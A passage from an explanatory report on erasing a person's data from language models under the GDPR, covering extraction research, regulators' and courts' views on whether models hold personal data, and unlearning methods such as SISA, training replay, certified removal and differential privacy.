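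Finally, a model can generate false claims about a real person. ChatGPT told a user that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children and gone to prison for it. The story was false, but it included the man's full name and details that resembled his real life. The campaign group noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator in March 2025, and the Irish regulator is now handling the case, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*. If the story didn't come from a training record, there is no record to delete. Removing the true information the model had about the man might not help either, and could leave less to contradict the false story.

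The reader of a single reply usually cannot tell whether the model memorised a statement or invented it. Pesch points out in *AI hot mess* that separating the two is hard without full access to the training data, which contains errors of its own. Someone who asks for erasure because of what a chatbot said may therefore be asking for the wrong remedy.

### Finding one person in a model

A controller that wants to erase what a model holds on Marta first has to find it. The shop can search its training file for her street and the date of her operation, but this shows only what went into the model. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Models in the dark* that a model fails to memorise many records and also generates information that was in none of them. Like the French regulator CNIL, they conclude that a controller must assess the model itself. The search may not even find all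 the training data about Marta. The engineers removed her name from the file, a relative may have written to the shop about her knee, and there may be another customer called Marta Lind.

Assessing the model means prompting it, and there is no limit to the possible prompts. A thousand prompts that produce nothing about Marta prove little, for the reason Cooper and colleagues give. If a prompt produces something about her, the shop needs accurate data to check whether it is true, but may have deleted that data at her request.

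Engineers also cannot work backwards from the parameters. According to Shrishak, the best available methods only estimate a single record's effect on them, and require a great deal of computation. Developers can plant "canaries", random made-up records, in the training data and test later whether the model reveals them. This measures how prone the model is to leaking in general, but does not show what it holds on one customer. Only a developer who controls the training can plant canaries, so the shop could not do this for a base model it bought.

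Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller need not keep or acquire extra data merely to identify someone. Grasshoff and colleagues suggest that probing a model for one person might count as processing extra data for this purpose, and might also reveal other people's data. They quote the CNIL's view that identifying a particular person in a model "does not seem possible today, in the general case", and that a controller could then show that it is unable to do so. They find this reasonable given present technology but call it a potentially dangerous loophole. It also gives a controller a stronger excuse if it knows less about its own model.

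### Removing one person can expose another

If the shop finds Marta's message, deletes it and retrains the model, this protects her but may make another customer's details easier to extract. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this effect in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, using GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They inserted real email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron into Wikipedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They then gave the model 25,000 prompts and recorded every address it produced. Finally, they deleted those addresses from the training data and fine-tuned the original model again.

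The same prompts now brought out addresses that the earlier model had not revealed. The researchers deleted these too and repeated the procedure until no further addresses appeared, which took four rounds. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Since two training runs can differ by chance, the researchers trained five more models without deleting anything. In every comparison, the models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than these five did.

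Carlini and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in image classifiers and called it the onion effect, because removing one layer of memorised examples exposes another. Borkar and colleagues found that the newly exposed addresses were already close to extraction in the first model, which had given them higher probabilities than the addresses that were never extracted. Other prompts might have extracted them from the start. The experiment therefore shows a change in who is most exposed, but not that the second group was safe before. It also used a small, old model and one type of data. But the team removed the data by retraining, the most thorough method, so better removal techniques would not solve the problem.

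Adding people has a similar effect. When Borkar and colleagues doubled the number of addresses in the training data, the number they could extract by random sampling rose from 57 to 283. Some of the increase came from addresses that were already in the data before the doubling. In the most extreme case, the number extracted from this original group rose about 7.5 times.

Addresses could also become extractable long after the model had processed them, when it later trained on text containing similar names. The researchers call this "assisted memorization". When they removed the text with overlapping names from the later training data and trained again, only ten of the 177 addresses they had identified could still be extracted. A shop that tests its model in March and finds nothing about Marta may therefore get a different result in June, after training it on the chats of a Marta Lindgren.

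Removing a person's data from a model can itself reveal that the model was trained on it. If an attacker can query the model before and after an update, differences between the answers may indicate whose data the developer deleted. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) mentions a related risk, the "Streisand effect", in which the developer pushes the forgetting too far and the model's unnaturally bad performance on a record reveals that the record was once in the training data.

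This gives the shop no grounds to refuse Marta's request, because her right does not depend on how the request affects other people. But it does mean the shop should test the new model for everyone's data, not just hers.

### Is the model itself personal data?

A person can direct an erasure request at a model only if the model contains personal data. Otherwise, the request applies only to the training data and the system's inputs and outputs. European regulators have disagreed since 2024 about whether models contain personal data.

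The data protection authority (DPA) of Hamburg took the narrower view in its July 2024 paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. The paper starts from the way a model breaks text into tokens. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model stores only mathematical relationships between such fragments. The EU's Court of Justice had treated things like IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, each of which points to a particular person or their property. The DPA argued that a token doesn't do this, and neither does the fact that "ller" often follows "Mü". It also rejected a comparison with encryption, because no key restores the whole training set.

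The authority knew about extraction and responded that a model may produce text that matches the training data by coincidence. It also argued that, under the Court's case law, information is personal only if someone can identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort, whereas an extraction attack takes expertise, money and access to the training data, and may be illegal.

Some of these answers have held up better than others. The comparison with control texts addresses the possibility of coincidence, at least for passages long enough to test. The authority also described extraction as happening with fine-tuned models, but the Pythia base models completed email addresses from a few lines of context. The argument about effort is stronger, because the usual attack requires knowing the preceding text, and Barmina and colleagues found that prompting with everyday sentences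 extracts much less.

According to PPC Land's *Large language models qualify as personal data*, a group of researchers directly challenged the reasoning about tokens. They replied to Hamburg, and to the Danish authority, which held a similar view, that the encoding format makes no difference to whether information is personal data. This seems right, since a hard disk also stores only magnetic patterns, which a program turns back into names. The difference is that a disk returns the name every time, while a model returns it with some probability.

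The European Data Protection Board made that probability the test. In Opinion 28/2024, published in December 2024, the EDPB (2024) rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are both "insignificant":

- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether or not they intended to.

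The assessment must consider all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use, and national authorities decide case by case. Grasshoff and colleagues quote the EDPB's reasoning that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if the model was not designed to reveal it.

The test has the advantage of depending on what people can extract from a model, which researchers can measure, rather than on a theory of how the model stores data. But the EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant", and developers have to show that personal data is unlikely to be extracted, using tools that are much better at showing that it can be. DLA Piper (2026) reports that in January 2026 the CNIL published a method for suppliers to assess and document whether a model falls under the GDPR. The test also applies to a model as a whole, so a controller may have to concede that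 its model is not anonymous and still be unable to say whether the model holds any data about Marta.

The answer may also depend on who has the model. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice accepted that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot trace it back to anyone, and Mondaq's *It's nothing personal* predicts that this will help some AI developers. A similar argument might apply to models, because the company that trained a model still has the texts to check its outputs against, while a shop that downloads it has only the parameters.

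Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* reported in August 2024 that the Hamburg paper had intensified an international debate over what happens to personal data in language models. California settled the question in its own law a month later, when the governor signed Assembly Bill 1008. The bill took effect in January 2025 and amended the state's consumer privacy law so that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

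This wording prevents companies from arguing that training has turned the data into mere numbers. It sets no threshold like the EDPB's "insignificant", and it does not distinguish between output that comes from memory and output that is a lucky guess. Read literally, it could cover almost any capable chatbot, although the privacy law as a whole excludes publicly available information, which makes up much of what a base model learns from. The definition establishes that the information is in the system but does not indicate where, so the practical difficulty of finding it remains.

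### What courts have decided since

No court seems to have ruled directly on whether a language model contains personal data under the GDPR. The closest case came in May 2025, when a consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, from training its models on users' public posts. The court refused, but the case concerned Meta's right to train, not the contents of a finished model. Pesch reports, citing two people who attended the hearing, that the head of the Hamburg authority abandoned his earlier opinion there. Germany's federal data protection commissioner also differed from the Hamburg paper soon afterwards, saying in the announcement of a consultation that AI models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim (BfDI, 2025).

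Copyright courts have gone further. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* reports that the court found it sufficient that song lyrics had gone into the model in some form and come out almost complete. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which is also a simplified version of the original. OpenAI has appealed.

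The same court ruled against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026. Suno argued, much as the Hamburg authority had, that its parameters contain only learned patterns. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the court held that a model reproduces a work if its parameters fix the work in a form that can be made perceptible by technical means. The court thought the matches were too long and complex to be accidental. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that this judgment is not final either.

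The English High Court reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, also in November 2025, finding that an image generator was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs it was trained on. Hacker (2026) discusses the two rulings as divergent in *AI in EU Law*. The Court of Justice may not resolve the matter soon. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar recommended that the Court treat the questions about training in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google as hypothetical and leave them unanswered (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). His opinion does not bind the judges.

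Even a final copyright ruling would apply only partly to personal data. Copyright protects the wording of a work, so a court looks for a recognisable copy. Famous lyrics also recur so often online that models memorise them well. Data protection law covers information about a person in any wording. An assistant that told a stranger about Marta's knee in new words would disclose her health data without infringing anyone's copyright.

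## Removal with a guarantee: retraining and certified methods

If the shop deletes Marta's message from its training file and retrains the assistant from scratch, the message has no influence on the new model. All faster methods that come with a guarantee use retraining as their reference. Because training is partly random, retraining could produce many different models, so the guarantee can only be that a faster method produces the same possible models with the same probabilities.

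### Exact unlearning

Write *D* for the training data, *F* for the forget set (the data to remove) and *D*∖*F* for the retain set (everything else). *A* is the training procedure and *U* the removal procedure. *U* achieves exact unlearning if, for every set *T* of possible models,

*P*(*U*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *F*) ∈ *T*) = *P*(*A*(*D*∖*F*) ∈ *T*)

The left side describes a model that the shop trained with Marta's message and then cleaned, and the right side describes a model that it trained without her message. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues defined the goal this way in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). As Xu, Du and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), the equality concerns everything the two procedures could have produced, so two models don't meet the definition just by giving the same answers to a list of prompts.

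Full retraining meets the definition automatically because it runs *A* on the retain set. It works for any kind of model and doesn't require knowing where in the parameters the message left traces. It also provides the standard for how a cleaned model should behave. Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2024), in *AI model disgorgement*, stress that forgetting an example is different from performing badly on it. A model that never processed Marta's message might still give "knee" a probability of 5% after "an operation on my left", so a method that pushes the probability to zero goes too far.

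Nobody can confirm exact unlearning by inspecting the finished model, because different training sets can lead to the same parameters. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore say the controller has to show that it ran an algorithm which, if implemented correctly, gives the right distribution. Marta would have to trust the shop's records, or an auditor who had checked them.

### What retraining costs

The cost of retraining depends on which stage of training has to be repeated. For pre-training, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives figures ranging from 10,000 chips for four weeks to 100,000 chips for three months. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, one complete run would cost roughly $13 million to $430 million, excluding staff and failed attempts. No company could pay that for every erasure request.

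Repeating a small fine-tuning run takes little computation by comparison. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) continued training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 passages of text in 53 minutes on a single chip. Fine-tuning on the shop's support chats is a job of roughly this size, so the shop could repeat it every month.

Retraining can also change how a model behaves. Achille and colleagues warn that the change can be large enough to disrupt the systems built around the model, even when the data stay the same. After each removal, the shop would have to check again that its assistant quotes the right return policy.

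### SISA

Bourtoule and colleagues made retraining cheaper by organising the original training so that each record could affect only a small part of the system. They called the method SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It works as follows:

1. Divide the training data at random into *S* shards, with each record in only one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, in isolation, so that no model receives updates from another shard.
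3. Divide each shard into *R* slices. Train on the first slice and save the parameters, continue on the first two slices together and save again, and so on until the model has processed the whole shard.
4. To answer a query, run all *S* models and aggregate their answers, by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities.

When Marta asks for erasure, the shop finds the shard and slice that contain her message and deletes the message. It then loads the parameters saved just before training on that slice and retrains from there. The other models stay as they are, because her message never affected them. The shop must also delete the old parameters it saved after training on her slice, since her message influenced them.

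With 20 shards, one request affects 5% of them. If *K* requests arrive together and fall on shards at random, each misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/*S*, so the expected share of shards that need retraining is

1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*

| Requests handled together | Shards affected, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

Handling the 20 requests one at a time would mean retraining one shard per request, which is as much work as training the whole system once. Handling them together takes 64% of that work. A controller normally has a month to answer a request, so the shop could collect requests and process them in monthly batches.

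The formula assumes that each request covers one record. If Marta's details appear in three messages in randomly chosen shards, her request alone affects about 14% of the system. The shop could avoid this by putting all of a customer's messages in the same shard, but it would have to do so before removing the customer numbers from the file. Bourtoule and colleagues also considered grouping people who are likely to ask for erasure, so that most requests fall on a few small shards. They cautioned that this could make the model less fair, because people from groups that a model treats badly may be the most likely to ask.

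Slicing reduces retraining less than sharding does. The shop repeats only the last stage if the record is in the last slice, but every stage if it is in the first. A single request takes, on average, 2/3 + 1/(3*R*) of the computation needed to retrain the whole shard, where *R* is the number of slices. With 50 slices this is 67%, and it stays above two thirds however many slices are used.

The published speed-ups come from image classifiers and a model of shopping habits, trained with 20 shards of 50 slices each:

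| Task | Requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (customers' shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 |

The ImageNet figure counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the model's five best guesses. The accuracy loss is large because each of the 20 models learns from only a twentieth of the photographs, which leaves few examples of each category. Starting from an already trained model reduces the loss. When the team adapted an ImageNet model to a smaller set of 100 categories, using 10 shards, the loss on the same measure was below one point. A company that fine-tunes a bought base model is in a similar position, but the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning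 data.

Bourtoule and colleagues found that the speed-up disappears once there are more than about three requests per shard. With 20 shards that is about 60 requests, which by the formula require retraining 95% of the shards. They thought this acceptable because Google's experience with the right to be forgotten suggested about one request per million records. A shop could receive many more after its customers read about a data breach.

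Storing the saved parameters is affordable. Twenty shards of 50 slices each require 1,000 sets. One saved state of Abdullah X's 2.8-billion-parameter model, including the optimiser's internal values, takes up 11.1 gigabytes, so 1,000 would need about 11 terabytes. At the cloud prices that Bourtoule and colleagues quoted in 2019, this would cost between $250 and $650 a month.

Running the system is the bigger obstacle for a language model, because 20 models instead of one would have to compute every token of every reply. Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025), in *DP2Unlearning*, consider SISA impractical for language models for this reason and because so many models would have to be trained and stored. SISA does have a side benefit. According to *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020), averaging over several models dilutes the influence of any one record, which makes it harder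 to work out whose data was removed by comparing answers before and after the removal.

### Replaying the training run

Abdullah X kept a single model and instead recorded its training precisely enough to run it again without the data to be forgotten. For each small batch, a log stored which records it contained, the random seed, the learning rate and the step it belonged to. The program also saved the model's state at intervals. To remove some records, he deleted them from the stored data, loaded the last state saved before any of them appeared, and repeated the rest of the run. The program replaced each deleted record with a dummy text that had a weight of zero.

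The result matched a separately run reference bit for bit. In the largest test, which removed a random 5% of the records from the 2.8-billion-parameter run, all 2,775,208,960 parameters and the optimiser state were identical. The method also worked on a model with 160 million parameters and on a version of Llama with about 1.5 billion, where it removed 400 of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Since the replay and the reference shared most of their code, an error in that code could have affected both equally.

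Replaying the training saved almost no time. For the largest model, it took 3,136 seconds, against 3,183 for the original run, because a random 5% of the data almost always includes something from the first few steps. If *m* records are scattered at random over a single pass through the data, the expected share of the run to repeat is about *m*/(*m* + 1), which is 50% for one record and 95% for 20. If the shop trained on its chats five times over, Marta's message would first appear, on average, halfway through the first pass, so removing it would mean repeating about 90% of the run.

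Replay takes little compute only when the data to be forgotten appear late in training. For a request confined to the last part of the 160-million-parameter run, Abdullah X had to repeat 41% of the steps. A developer who expects certain data to cause trouble can therefore place them at the end of training, but can't predict which ordinary customers will later ask for deletion.

His experiments also make the definition of exact unlearning more precise. He compared three ways of training without the forgotten records: replacing them with dummy texts, shrinking the affected batches, and repacking the remaining records into full batches. All three used the same retained data but produced different parameters. Each result can legitimately be called "a model trained without Marta", so a controller that claims an exact match has to specify which one it matched.

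The log keeps the identifiers of deleted records to mark their places, and an identifier that points to a customer may itself be personal data. The method also needs states saved before the request arrives, so it cannot remove data from a model whose developer did not save them.

### Removable parts for language models

Newer designs apply SISA's idea to parts of a language model, which avoids keeping twenty complete copies. This part is usually an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that a developer trains while leaving the base model fixed. The shop could train one adapter for each group of customers. To remove Marta's message, it would delete her group's adapter or retrain it without her message.

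Deleting the adapter is immediate, but the assistant also loses whatever it learned from everyone else in the group. Deletion therefore works better for withdrawing a whole source than for meeting one person's request. A publisher that ends its licence, for example, might have its own adapter. According to Achille and colleagues, removing one part of many also leaves the system's behaviour more stable than complete retraining would. They describe a design with adapters light enough to train and run on thousands of shards in parallel. Another design computes a simple adapter directly from averages of the data, so a developer can remove a single example without retraining, but the adapter is somewhat less accurate.

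Abdullah X describes two systems from 2025 that separate data in different ways. S3T isolates data in a sequence of small trainable components. LMEraser leaves the model unchanged and divides private data among separately tuned prompts, which are learned inputs that steer the model. A third approach, by Muresanu and colleagues, replaces fine-tuning with examples placed in the model's input, so removing an example does not require changing any parameters.

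Running many adapters side by side slows down the replies, and merging them into one avoids this. Al Mahmud and colleagues describe Adapter Partition and Aggregation, a method for language models that recommend products. It trains an adapter on each shard and combines them, so the system answers as fast as before. They also say that the method generalises poorly, needs a lot of memory and does not scale well to large collections. The developer has to keep the separate adapters to be able to repeat the merge without one of them, and any further training of the merged model mixes their contributions again.

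A developer could also reserve a block of parameters inside the model, let the sensitive records update only that block, and delete the block later. The guarantee is weaker because training adjusts the other parameters while the block is active, so their values depend partly on the block and indirectly on the sensitive records. Deleting the block gives exact unlearning only if no update to the other parameters depended on it.

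These designs can remove only the data that the developer assigned to a removable part. If Marta's forum post was used to train the base model, deleting adapters will not remove its influence.

### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, relaxed the requirement. They allowed the cleaned model's distribution to differ from the retrained model's by a limited factor. In the notation used above, with *F* consisting of one record, a procedure *U* achieves ε-certified removal if, for every set *T* of possible models, every training set and every record in it,

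*e*^(−ε) ≤ *P*(*U*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *F*) ∈ *T*) / *P*(*A*(*D*∖*F*) ∈ *T*) ≤ *e*^ε

If ε is 0, both limits equal 1 and the removal is exact. A larger ε permits a larger difference. A version with a second number, δ, allows a small amount of slack:

*P*(*U*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *F*) ∈ *T*) ≤ *e*^ε · *P*(*A*(*D*∖*F*) ∈ *T*) + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. Roughly, δ limits the probability that the guarantee given by ε fails.

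What ε means for Marta becomes clearer if someone examines the assistant and wonders whether the shop once trained it on her message and then removed it. Suppose this person starts with a suspicion of 50%. With δ at 0, the definition limits how far the model can raise it:

| ε | Largest ratio, *e*^ε | Suspicion can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
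| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

A guarantee with an ε of 10 is therefore mathematically valid but gives Marta almost no protection. A controller that advertises "certified" removal without publishing its ε has not said how much it removed.

Guo and colleagues show that a model can still reveal that it was trained on deleted data even when its parameters are close to those of a retrained model. Suppose the shop sorts its messages with a simple model that has one weight for each word, and only Marta's message contains the name of her street. A model trained without her message would give that word a weight of exactly 0. If the removal procedure reduces the weight from 0.8 to 0.001, the parameters are very close to those of the retrained model, but the remaining 0.001 proves that her message was in the training data.

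### Differential privacy

The definition is an adaptation of differential privacy, a standard that dates from 2006 and limits how much any one person's record can affect the result of a calculation. A training procedure *A* is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record,

*P*(*A*(*D*) ∈ *T*) ≤ *e*^ε · *P*(*A*(*D*′) ∈ *T*)

If the shop trains this way, it already has certified removal with the same ε. It can answer Marta's request by leaving the model unchanged, because a model trained with her message is nearly indistinguishable from one trained without it. Certified removal does not require differential privacy, however. A program that classifies each new message by looking up the most similar stored one is not differentially private, but deleting a stored message removes it exactly.

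Training a neural network with differential privacy usually changes the gradient step in two ways. It first limits the length of each record's gradient, so that an unusual record cannot push the parameters further than an ordinary one. It then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients in the batch, which hides the contribution of any single record.

This protection reduces accuracy, and Guo and colleagues note that most differentially private models lose a good deal of it even when ε is large. If ε were 0, the model could learn nothing, because no record could affect it. The protection also weakens when one person has several records in the data. If three of Marta's messages are in the file and each has an ε of 1, the limit for all three together is 3, which means a ratio of about 20.

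Researchers disagree about whether differential privacy counts as removal. Bourtoule and colleagues say it does not, because a person who asks for erasure wants their data to have no influence, and differential privacy leaves a small influence. Xu and colleagues add that it limits influence in advance but does not carry out a later request to remove particular information. Al Mahmud and colleagues argue that privacy law does not require full removal, because the GDPR no longer applies to data once they are anonymous. Their argument depends on the value of ε. They report that the inventors of differential privacy recommend an ε of at most 1 and consider anything above 10 too weak to protect against disclosure.

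The DP2Unlearning paper proposes starting from a base model trained with differential privacy. The developer trains this model either on text in which a program has randomly replaced revealing phrases with similar ones, or with noisy gradients. Because the base model is somewhat less capable, the developer fine-tunes a copy on the original text and deploys the copy. When a removal request arrives, the developer returns to the base model and fine-tunes it again without the data to be forgotten. In the paper's experiments, this took about half as much computation as retraining from scratch and produced a similarly capable model. The guarantee is only as strong as the base model's ε, and the developer has to keep the base model indefinitely.

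### One Newton step and some noise

Guo and colleagues wanted to avoid both full retraining and the loss of accuracy that comes with differential privacy. Their method works for linear models, which multiply each feature of a record by a weight and add up the results. Such models still have many uses, including spam filters and credit scores. They assume that training minimises

*L*(*w*; *D*) = Σ ℓ(*w*·*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) + (λ*n*/2)‖*w*‖²

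Here *x*ᵢ contains the features of record *i*, *y*ᵢ is the correct answer, ℓ is the loss on one record and *n* is the number of records. The last term keeps the weights small, and λ sets its strength. The loss has to be convex, meaning it forms a single bowl, so it has exactly one lowest point, *w*\*. Training always ends there, whatever the order of the records.

At the bottom of the bowl, the slopes contributed by all the records cancel out. Taking Marta's record away leaves a slope, because the lowest point of the remaining data is somewhere else. A Newton step estimates where by dividing the slope by the curvature:

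*w*⁻ = *w*\* + *H*⁻¹Δ, with Δ = λ*w*\* + ∇ℓ(*w*\*·*x*, *y*)

Δ is the slope that Marta's record (*x*, *y*) contributed. *H*, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data. It describes how sharply the bowl curves in each direction.

The earlier model that stores the average of its records illustrates the step. With Marta's record of 10 and the next customer's 4, the loss ½(*w* − 10)² + ½(*w* − 4)² is lowest at *w*\* = 7. Here λ is 0, the slope from Marta's record is 7 − 10 = −3, and the curvature of the remaining loss is 1. The step gives 7 + (−3)/1 = 4, which is exactly the average without her record.

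The step is exact for a squared loss because the curvature is the same everywhere. For logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no questions, the curvature changes, so the step lands slightly off the new lowest point. Guo and colleagues measure the error by the slope that remains there. If no record's features have a length above 1, this slope is at most 1/(λ²(*n* − 1)). With λ at 0.01, the bound is about 0.01 for a million records but 1 for ten thousand. For smaller collections, they offer a tighter bound calculated from the actual data.

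Even a small remaining slope could point towards the deleted record, like the weight of 0.001 for Marta's street. Guo and colleagues hide it with noise. Before training, the program draws a random vector *b* and adds *b*·*w* to the loss, which shifts the lowest point by a random amount. If the remaining slope is never longer than ε′ and each component of *b* comes from a normal distribution with a spread of *c*ε′/ε, the method achieves certified removal with the chosen ε and

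δ = 1.5 · *e*^(−*c*²/2)

If δ is one in 100,000, *c* must be about 4.9. With ε′ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the spread of the noise is then about 0.05. Halving ε doubles the noise, so a stronger guarantee makes the model less accurate.

The errors also accumulate. After *T* separate removals, the remaining slope may be *T* times as large, and the original noise no longer hides it at the same ε. The shop would have to decide before training how many removals to allow for, and retrain once it used them up.

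### Where the proof stops

Most of these assumptions fail for the neural networks behind language models. Their loss has many low points, and the one that training approaches depends on the starting values and the order of the data, so there is no single *w*\* to move to. Training usually stops before it reaches any low point, so the slopes do not cancel. The curvature may also be zero or negative in some directions, in which case the Newton step has no sensible value or leads uphill.

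Even without these problems, the size of the Hessian would be an obstacle. It has one entry for each pair of parameters, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. For linear models in which the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of records, one Newton step is also not enough to certify the removal of even a single record, although two steps are.

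As Bourtoule and colleagues describe it, Guo and colleagues get around this by certifying only the last layer of a network. The developer trains the lower layers on public data, or with differential privacy, and then uses their output as the input to a linear model. If the lower layers were trained on public data without differential privacy, the certificate doesn't cover that data, which would again include Marta's post on a public forum.

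Later researchers have tried to certify changes to the whole network. *SoK* (2026), a survey, divides their methods into two main kinds. One approximates the Newton step without calculating the full Hessian. The other, noisy fine-tuning, adds noise to the trained parameters and then continues training on the retain set, often adding further noise at each step. With enough noise, the starting point has little effect, and the result approaches what the same procedure would have produced from a model trained without Marta's data. The most recent versions no longer assume that the loss is smooth, so they can be applied to larger networks.

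So much noise can destroy what the network has learned. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) addresses this by adding the noise to one part of the parameter space after another. Achille and colleagues describe a trade-off behind all such methods. A fast estimate of a record's influence is less accurate and needs more noise to cover its errors, which makes the model worse, while retraining takes the most computation and leaves the best model. They add that for complex networks, developers have to measure by experiment how much information remains, rather than rely on a proof.

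Published values of ε also need converting to the same measure before they can be compared. Some researchers prove their bounds using Rényi divergence, a different measure of the distance between two distributions, which has its own ε and an additional setting, α. According to *The Unseen Threat* (2026), the ordinary ε equals the Rényi ε plus log(1/δ)/(α − 1). With α at 10 and δ at one in 100,000, a Rényi bound of 1 corresponds to an ordinary ε of about 2.3. The largest permitted ratio is then almost 10, compared with 2.7 for an ordinary ε of 1.

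Some of the strongest theoretical results don't concern privacy. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, study how well one can estimate the retrained model from the original model, the forget set and a small sample of the retain set. For models with a squared loss, they prove that no method can do substantially better than theirs. Their aim is to correct the bias from outliers or faulty data, and they do not require the result to be independent of what was removed. The shop could use their method to undo the effect of a thousand spam messages, but to remove Marta's message it would also need to add noise.

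### When the order of training decides the result

The methods described so far need the retain set, a specially prepared training run, or both. Developers of large language models often want to use the forget set alone, because reprocessing even a small part of the retain set takes a lot of compute. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that methods that use only the forget set cannot in general match a retrained model.

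A method is called local if it uses only gradients calculated on the forget set. The simplest example is gradient ascent, which reverses training by moving the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on that set. The target is "retrain equivalence", meaning that the average squared difference between the predictions of the cleaned model and those of a retrained one stays below a chosen limit. This is a looser standard than exact unlearning because it compares only predictions, not parameters.

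The toy model with one parameter, which each record pulls halfway towards itself, shows what goes wrong. It ended at 4.5 after Marta's 10 and the next customer's 4, and at 2 without Marta. If her record comes last instead, the model ends at 6, but the target is still 2. One step of gradient ascent now pushes the parameter away from 10 by half its distance from 10:

| | Marta first | Marta last |
|---|---|---|
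| After training | 4.5 | 6 |
| After one removal step | 1.75 | 4 |
| After two removal steps | −2.375 | 1 |
| Target | 2 | 2 |

One step brings the first model almost to the target but leaves the second far away, while two steps bring the second closer but ruin the first. No fixed number of steps works for both, and the gap between the models grows by half with each step, from 1.5 to 2.25 to 3.375. A method that uses only Marta's record and the current parameters cannot determine which history produced those parameters.

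Yu and colleagues proved the general version for linear regression with more parameters than records, trained in two stages on different data. After *t* steps of gradient ascent, once *t* is large enough, the squared difference between the predictions of the two models is at least

*c* · (1 + ρ)^(2*t*)

where *c* and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data and the step size. The difference therefore grows exponentially. Both models have the same retrained model as their target, so after enough steps at least one of them must miss it.

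Nobody has proved this for deep networks, but the team observed the same divergence in Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each base model in four stages: general instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They placed the refusals first, second, third or last and kept the other stages in the same order. They then removed the refusals with gradient ascent and two refinements of it. Depending on the order, the effect of the removal on accuracy in mathematics differed by more than 20 percentage points. The models diverged within a few steps, and smaller steps did not prevent it.

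Removal was nearly always slowest when the forget set had come last in training. With gradient ascent on the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the average log probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 if the refusals had been the first stage and by 2.9 if they had been the last. The order also affected how thoroughly the model forgot. Separately, the researchers taught a smaller Llama model two wordings of the same unwanted answer, in six orders, and then removed one. The other survived in four of the six cases. If a shop removed the sentence about Marta's operation this way, the assistant might still be able to describe the operation in other words.

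The experiments did not include a retrained model, so they show that the outcomes differ but not how far each was from the target. The proof also does not apply to methods that use the retain set, prepare for removal during training, or are certified under stronger assumptions. Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: it needs only the forget set, it works without knowledge of the training history, and its result matches the retrained model.

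The shop usually cannot find out how a base model it bought was trained, but it knows how it fine-tuned the model itself. It trained on the support chats last. Gradient ascent removes Marta's message most slowly in that order, but retraining takes the least compute, provided the shop has kept a copy of the model from before that stage.

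## Adjusting a trained language model to forget

If the shop cannot retrain its assistant without Marta's message, it can train the assistant a little further in a way that weakens what the message taught it. This gives the developer two opposing aims: the model should predict the forget set worse than before, and the retain set as well as before. Most methods look for parameters *w* that make a sum of three terms small. Slightly simplified from the survey by Xu and colleagues, the sum is

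*J*(*w*) = *a* · *G*(*w*; *F*) + *b* · *L*(*w*; *R*) + *c* · Ω(*w*, *w*₀)

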